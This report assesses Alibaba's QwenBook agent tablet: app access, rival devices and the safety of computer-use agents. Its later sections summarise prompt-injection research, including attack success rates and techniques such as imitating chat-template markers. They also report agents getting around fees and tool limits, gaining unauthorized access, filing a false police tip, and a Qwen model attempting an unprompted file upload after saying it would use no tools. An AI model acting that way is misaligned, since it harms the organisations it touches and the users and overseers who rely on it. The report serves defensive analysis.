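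Early tests matched the rules. National Business Daily's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) reports that the assistant couldn't operate WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao when a reporter tried to post, shop and order food through them on the day the phone went on sale. This was during the notice period, when the assistant wasn't supposed to use apps without consent. 伯虎财经's *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026) reports that it could call a car, book flights and hotels, and turn recorded meetings into summaries and slides in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app. It still couldn't order a meal through Taobao, Meituan or JD.com.

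The conflict has also affected people who weren't using the agent in the app. Users can still operate the apps on the refusal list by hand, but in late September some owners of the new phone were logged out of Tencent's game Honor of Kings. The Doubao team said it was discussing the problem with Tencent. If Tencent's security checks reacted to the phone's system software, these owners lost access to the game because their phone had the agent, even while it was idle.

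Demand for the second-generation Doubao phone looked healthy at launch. 深眸财经's *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026) reports more than 370,000 reservations on JD.com, against about 200,000 phones in stock. The company said sales passed 100 million yuan in the first second, or roughly 17,000 phones at the starting price. These figures reflect interest before most buyers had used the phone, so they don't show whether people kept using the agent.

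In mid-October, the makers of WeChat, Taobao and Alipay were still refusing to let the assistant use their apps. The assistant may work with different apps in December, because app makers can change their minds and ByteDance is opening up other apps in stages.

### Apps that adapt to the agent

QwenBook is supposed to work mainly with apps that their makers have adapted to OS CLI. Other companies have also been moving toward apps adapted for AI agents, and the table compares their methods with simulated taps.

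| Method | Example | How the agent gets something done | What the app maker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated taps | Doubao phones | It reads the screen and the phone sends a tap to the app | Little, unless it refuses or blocks the agent |
| Functions offered by the app | StepFun's STEPX Neo | It calls a function by name | Which functions exist |
| Requests handed to the app | Honor phones with WeChat | It passes on the request, and WeChat sends the message or starts the call | The whole action, since the phone's AI never sees WeChat's screen |

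According to LatePost, Apple has also given up a plan for Siri to read the screen directly, and now relies on functions that developers choose to offer. Google has a similar system of functions, but its newest Pixel phones can also operate the screens of a few partners' delivery, grocery and taxi apps.

STEPX Neo is the closest test of QwenBook's approach. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, released an early version two days before ByteDance published its list of refusals. Its agent never reads the screen or simulates taps. 定焦One reports that almost a hundred companies agreed to work with it, including Alipay, Meituan, the taxi company Didi and parts of Tencent. Alipay and Meituan were refusing Doubao's taps the same week, so they seem to have objected at least partly to Doubao's method.

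Meituan opened only its errand service to StepFun's agent, not food delivery, and WeChat didn't take part at all. The companies on QwenBook's partner list may also offer only some of their functions, and Alibaba hasn't said which ones each will provide. For example, Alipay's AI payment service, which is on the list, might let the agent pay for a print order but not search past transactions or send money to a friend.

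Alipay is also an Alibaba affiliate, so its support is weak evidence of what independent companies will do. WPS is better evidence. It blocked Doubao's taps, yet its maker, Kingsoft, is working with Alibaba on QwenBook. Kingsoft may prefer commands to taps, or it may have got better terms from Alibaba.

Tencent will be harder to win over. Huxiu reports that WeChat works with phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi but has left out ByteDance, a direct competitor. Alibaba also competes with Tencent, in payments, cloud computing and AI assistants. *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* (李, 2026) lists Alibaba's own Qwen chatbot among the apps that refused to work with the Doubao phone assistant, so Alibaba can hardly expect Tencent to be more generous with QwenBook.

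Developers also have to adapt each app, and they have little reason to do so for a tablet that nobody owns yet. But if the tablet's agent works with few apps, people have little reason to buy it. Alibaba could ease this problem by letting OS CLI use the MCP connections that developers have already built for other agents, but it is unknown whether the company will.

### Googlebook

Google based Googlebook OS on Android, which already had plenty of apps, and added a desktop and browser from ChromeOS, its older laptop system. Dell, Lenovo, HP, Acer and Asus make the machines. They have the hardware of an ordinary good laptop, with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and an Intel or Qualcomm processor. ifanr listed starting prices of $899 to $1,299 before sales began on 4 October.

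The agent is Google's Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts Gemini Intelligence automation features, Googlebook laptop series* (2026), it can carry out multistep tasks in Android apps. For example, a user could photograph a travel brochure and ask Gemini to book the trip. Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, which covers phones, gives the example of ordering ingredients for a taco night. Gemini fills the shopping cart, and the user checks the list and confirms. On the Doubao phone, the agent similarly prepares an order and the user approves it.

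Reviewers liked the laptops' hardware much better than their software. After more than a week of use, Li (2026) wrote in *Googlebook OS review* that the software had the beginnings of a desktop system but was a "rough first take". Tom's Hardware's *Googlebooks from Dell, Lenovo, and HP tested* concluded that the hardware was sound but Google had rushed the software. In *Acer Googlebook 14 Review*, Doud (2026) gave the laptop 6 out of 10 because things worked, but often with more friction than expected. The headline of Hardawar's *Dell XPS Googlebook review* (2026) was harsher, calling the platform "useless".

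In *Lenovo Googlebook 15 Review*, Barr (2026) praised one Gemini feature, Rambler, on a $1,150 model but listed "pointless Gemini features" among the drawbacks. Many apps, including some of Google's own, made poor use of the large screen. QwenBook could have the same problem, and Alibaba has less influence than Google over Android developers.

Barr also had trouble moving work between phone and laptop. Transfers worked at home, more reliably for documents than for email, but Barr had trouble pairing the devices on airport and hotel Wi-Fi and on a phone hotspot. Google's design needs a network that lets the devices find each other directly. Alibaba wants QwenBook's owners to follow and take over tasks from a phone. It could avoid the pairing problem by connecting both devices through its data centers, but more of the owner's data would then pass through its servers.

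These reviews are only weak evidence about agents, because they judge the whole laptop and their verdicts don't include a success rate for multi-step tasks. There also seem to be no public sales figures. But the reviews suggest that people will judge QwenBook first as a computer, and that a capable agent may not make up for missing features or awkward apps.

### Qwen Intelligence

Alibaba can also put its agents on other companies' devices through Qwen Intelligence, its platform for phone makers. Zhang reports that Honor is developing specialized models for the platform with Alibaba. The first devices were to be the Magic9 phones, due on 28 September, and the Robot Phone.

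Under this arrangement, Honor supplies the phone and its system permissions, while Alibaba supplies models and agents. Alibaba can reach Honor's customers without paying for factories, repairs or unsold stock. But Honor has its own assistant, YOYO, and can presumably decide how prominent Alibaba's agents are and how much user data they can access. Honor could also switch to another supplier. With QwenBook, Alibaba makes these decisions itself but takes on the cost of selling a computer.

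WeChat already accepts requests from Honor's assistant, but Alibaba may not get the same access for QwenBook. An Honor phone with Alibaba's models might therefore be able to send a WeChat message when QwenBook can't. That depends on whether Tencent's terms allow the use of another company's model.

### From phones and laptops to an office tablet

Much of the evidence from phones concerns ordering meals, booking taxis and shopping. Office work depends more on files, which can move between programs. If a colleague sends a report as an ordinary document, an agent can read it without access to the program that created it. App makers' refusals to work with agents should therefore do less damage on an office tablet.

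App blocks would still do QwenBook some harm. Tencent's meeting, document and workplace messaging apps are among those that blocked Doubao, according to 深蓝财经. A company that relies on them would get much less from QwenBook unless Tencent provides commands for them. A company that already uses Alibaba's DingTalk would be a more natural customer, just as the Doubao phone handles meetings well in ByteDance's own Feishu. Employers also have more bargaining power than phone owners, since a firm that buys 500 licenses for an office program can ask its maker to support the agent.

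Demand for the Doubao phone is less relevant because most people replace their phones every few years anyway, and the agent comes with the new one. An office worker who already has a laptop would have to buy QwenBook as an extra machine or give up the laptop.

The time an agent can save also depends on the task. 定焦One observes that people won't change their habits if giving the agent a task, waiting and checking the result is more trouble than doing it themselves. An agent can save at most a minute on a taxi that takes one minute to book by hand. If a report takes two hours by hand, and describing the job and checking the result take 15 minutes, a successful attempt saves an hour and 45 minutes and a failed attempt wastes 15 minutes. The agent then saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in eight. At the 21.2% success rate that Alibaba's best agent reached on OSWorld 2.0,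 the average saving would be about ten minutes per report, and at 50% it would be 45 minutes. This assumes that the user notices every failure and that a failed attempt does no harm.

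## Safety experiments on similar agents

The estimate of time saved assumed that a failed attempt wastes 15 minutes but does no other harm. An agent that can send email, pay bills and delete files can do more harm than that, and there is almost no direct evidence of how often QwenBook's agent would do so. ifanr, Caixin and Sina mention no security test of the device by Alibaba or anyone else, and outside researchers had no finished product to test.

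Alibaba has described protections for some of its other agents. CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026) reports that QoderWork has an isolated workspace for sensitive tasks and edits files without uploading them. Alibaba Cloud offers companies short-lived permissions for their agents and an automated system that attacks the agents to find weaknesses. These descriptions don't show how well the protections work, and QwenBook may not use any of them.

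### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Suppose Lin, the project manager from the earlier example, asks an agent to summarize a supplier's delivery terms. At the bottom of the supplier's page, someone has jokingly told AI assistants to end with a pancake recipe. A person would ignore that line, but the agent may add a recipe to the summary.

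This can happen because the model receives everything as one long text. The harness marks where Lin's request ends and the page begins, and developers train models to obey only the request. But an instruction on the page still looks like an instruction, so the training makes the mistake rarer without preventing it entirely. An agent that works from screenshots has the same weakness, because the screenshot includes the instruction. An agent that uses commands can encounter such instructions in anything a tool returns, such as an email or a comment in a document.

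A recipe is harmless, but the same mistake could lead an agent to send a confidential file to a stranger. To do that, the agent needs access to the file, text from an outsider, and a way to send data out. An agent that only summarizes public web pages has no private files to leak. Alibaba wants QwenBook's agent to work across the user's files, apps, cloud services and attached hardware, so it could easily have all three during an ordinary working day.

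An injected line could also be saved in QwenBook's store of past work and, like any other mistake saved there, affect later reports. The risk is greater when an agent works unattended, because nobody is there to notice the first odd step. An agent that began writing about pancakes at three in the morning could take dozens more steps before Lin saw it and could stop it.

### How often attacks succeed

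Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines as the fraction of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's target action. A stricter measure counts a test case as a successful attack if any of several attempts works, which better reflects an attacker who can keep trying.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest of the experiments, a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models that used tools, wrote code or operated computers. An attack succeeded only if it produced a harmful action and concealed it. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for individual models. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't.

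Even rates this low can matter over a year. Suppose an agent reads 50 outside texts a day and one in 1,000 contains a well-made injection. It would read about 18 injections a year. At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one works is about 9%. At 8.5%, it is about 80%. The number of injections is invented, but the example shows how much the choice of model could matter. In the competition, a model's family and training also predicted its resistance better than its general ability did, so Qwen3.8-Max's good benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well it would resist.

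Tests with a fixed list of attacks can make agents look safer than they are. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a prepared injection and then with versions revised in response to what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts per task. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, and others to change something in the application. The table gives the success rates for six of the seven agents.

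| Model | Original injection | After revision | Revised, answer only | Revised, change in the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

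Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original injections but was far more vulnerable to the revised ones. Luck doesn't explain Kimi's result, because 64 independent tries, each with a 0.6% chance of success, would succeed on about 32% of the tasks, not the observed 95%. An attacker could buy a QwenBook and practice injections on it in the same way before sending one to somebody else.

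An injection's success also depends on how closely it resembles the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections unrelated to the user's task with ones close to it. For Lin, an unrelated injection might ask for a recipe, and a close one might change a delivery date from the 4th to the 14th. The table shows how often injections succeeded within three attempts on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. It counts only cases in which the agent reached the injected text.

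| Model | Unrelated target | Close target, wrong result | Close target, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

The wrong date is the more worrying case for office work, because Lin could easily miss it in a two-page report.

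Meta trained Meta-SecAlign specifically to resist injections, yet two general-purpose models did better against the close targets. This suggests that training against one kind of injection may not protect well against another. But Meta-SecAlign is built on an older model, so a clean measure of the defense would require attacking the same model with and without the special training.

### Tests on Qwen and on screens

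*ChatInject* (2025) tested agents running six models, including Qwen-3, an older model related to QwenBook's cloud models. On InjecAgent, a test that includes data theft, making the hidden text imitate the markers that separate the user's messages from other text raised the attack's success rate against Qwen-3 from 8.5% to 39.4%. Adding an invented conversation that led up to the instruction raised it to 65.9%.

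The Qwen-3 agent also completed fewer of the user's own tasks in AgentDojo's workplace chat, travel and banking tests, falling from 50.9% under an ordinary injection to 28.3% under one with imitation markers.

Alibaba could partly counter this attack by having QwenBook's harness remove such markers from outside text before the model receives it. That wouldn't stop the invented conversation, which succeeded in 60.9% of the AgentDojo cases even without imitation markers.

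Agents that work from the screen are vulnerable too. *VPI-Bench* (2025) showed agents prompt injections on five platforms, including a shop, a news site and email, and averaged the results of three runs. On Amazon, a computer-use agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the attacker's task in 5.56% of cases and completed it in 4.44%. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 47.78% and 31.67%, so the agent failed to finish about a third of the harmful tasks it began. Both models are long out of date, and agents will probably get better at completing attackers' tasks as they get better at office work.

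These rates can't be applied to QwenBook, because the Qwen result is for an older model in a different harness and none of the tests used OS CLI. Even less is known about the tablet's 4-billion-parameter model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse in *BrowseSafe++* than the larger Sonnet 5, which suggests that small models may be more vulnerable. All the agents in these studies obeyed some injections, so QwenBook's agent almost certainly will too. A low attack success rate from Alibaba would be more convincing if the testers could revise their attacks.

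### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

Agents sometimes take harmful steps even when nobody has tried to mislead them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models acted wrongly on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. It also got around a token or fee requirement for data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool.

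Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits the server case better than the others. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

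Anthropic had reported more serious incidents a month earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An office agent could similarly mistake a live customer database for a practice copy.

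These cases come from one company's tests and internal use, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for other agents. But they show that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. On QwenBook, an agent that can't open a colleague's locked file might look for an old copy in a shared folder, even though Lin would have wanted it to stop and ask.

On 26 October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the QwenBook prototype's two cloud models, as the official version based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

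Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) describes what happened when Cohere asked Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba Cloud storage. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

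The evidence for deliberate spying is weak. The string was a placeholder, Cohere saw such behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere ran it again. Researchers quoted in the press thought the behavior was more likely left over from training. Cohere also sells competing models to companies that worry about where their data goes. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". One model's behavior does not support such a broad claim. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

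Behavior this rare could still matter on a popular device. If it occurs in one call in 100,000, an agent that makes 300 calls a day would do it about once a year, but 100,000 such agents would together do it about 300 times a day. Alibaba may have trained the behavior out of the finished Flash model.

### Protections and their costs

The most dependable protections are limits that the harness enforces, since they hold even when an injection has misled the model. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks got Claude Sonnet 5 to change something in an application in 7.9% of cases. Read-only access would prevent such changes, but the agent could still give a wrong answer. Narrow permissions also interrupt legitimate work, for example when the agent needs last month's report but can't open the folder it's in.

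Keeping the agent in a separate workspace, which developers call a sandbox, limits the damage in a similar way, and it worked in Cohere's test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests found no model breaking through its sandbox, though models made use of several configuration errors. A sandbox is less convenient because someone has to bring in the files the agent needs and move the results out.

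QwenBook's workspace can't be sealed like Cohere's because the agent has to reach cloud models in Alibaba's data centers. A rule that blocks all traffic to Alibaba Cloud would cut off the agent's best models, so the system would need to allow requests to the models while refusing uploads to unknown storage. A company could check such a rule more easily if Alibaba published the addresses that QwenBook uses.

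Approval works best just before a step that the user can't undo. A person asked to approve the police tip would probably have noticed that it was false. The request should show the exact text, recipient or amount that the harness will send, because a misled model could write a misleading summary. Approval is less useful against a wrong delivery date, which looks like any other line in a report.

Too many approval requests would make people careless. If an agent does ten tasks a day and each needs two approvals of 15 seconds, the approvals take five minutes. Approving all of the tasks' 300 steps at five seconds each would take 25 minutes, and most people would soon stop reading the requests. Qwen's programming agent, Qwen Code, requests confirmation only once, when it first uses its desktop controls. This suits a programmer who is watching, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that makes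 payments at night.

A second program can check actions automatically. In its tests, Anthropic uses a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or to probe the test environment aggressively. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms could be a nuisance on an office computer. If one step in 10,000 is harmful and the checker wrongly flags 0.5% of good steps, an agent that takes 300 steps a day would set off about three false alarms every two days, or about 50 for each harmful step. If each alarm ended the task, owners would be tempted to turn the checker off.

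Action logs require little effort from the user, but they help only after the agent has acted. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access covered about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A QwenBook owner would need something simpler, such as a morning list of the files changed and messages sent overnight. The log would also contain private information, so it would need protection too.

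Processing data on the tablet keeps it away from the cloud provider. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's new CoPaw 1.0 targets local AI deployment with enhanced security* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that small local models improve privacy and security in its personal assistant, CoPaw. The privacy claim is reasonable as long as the assistant doesn't send the data elsewhere. The security claim is weaker, because a local model can follow injected instructions just as a cloud model can, and if it has access to email, it can still send files out. A local model will probably also make more ordinary mistakes.

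### Chinese rules for agents on devices

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, would apply to much of what Alibaba plans for QwenBook. It limits how long companies can keep data, requires them to collect no more than they need, and makes them get separate consent for sensitive information such as medical records and financial accounts. An agent that reads the whole screen could come across both within minutes, and Lin's consent wouldn't cover a colleague's medical details in an open email. The law exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, but not an employer that records a meeting.

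The 2023 interim measures on generative AI bar companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping input that could identify a user. Alibaba would have to follow these rules for QwenBook's cloud models if it sells the tablet to consumers there.

If the new financial-industry standard on agents also covers tablets, QwenBook's agent would need a bank's consent even to check a balance on the screen. Using an official command from the bank would be easier, and the bank could then limit the agent to reading the balance.
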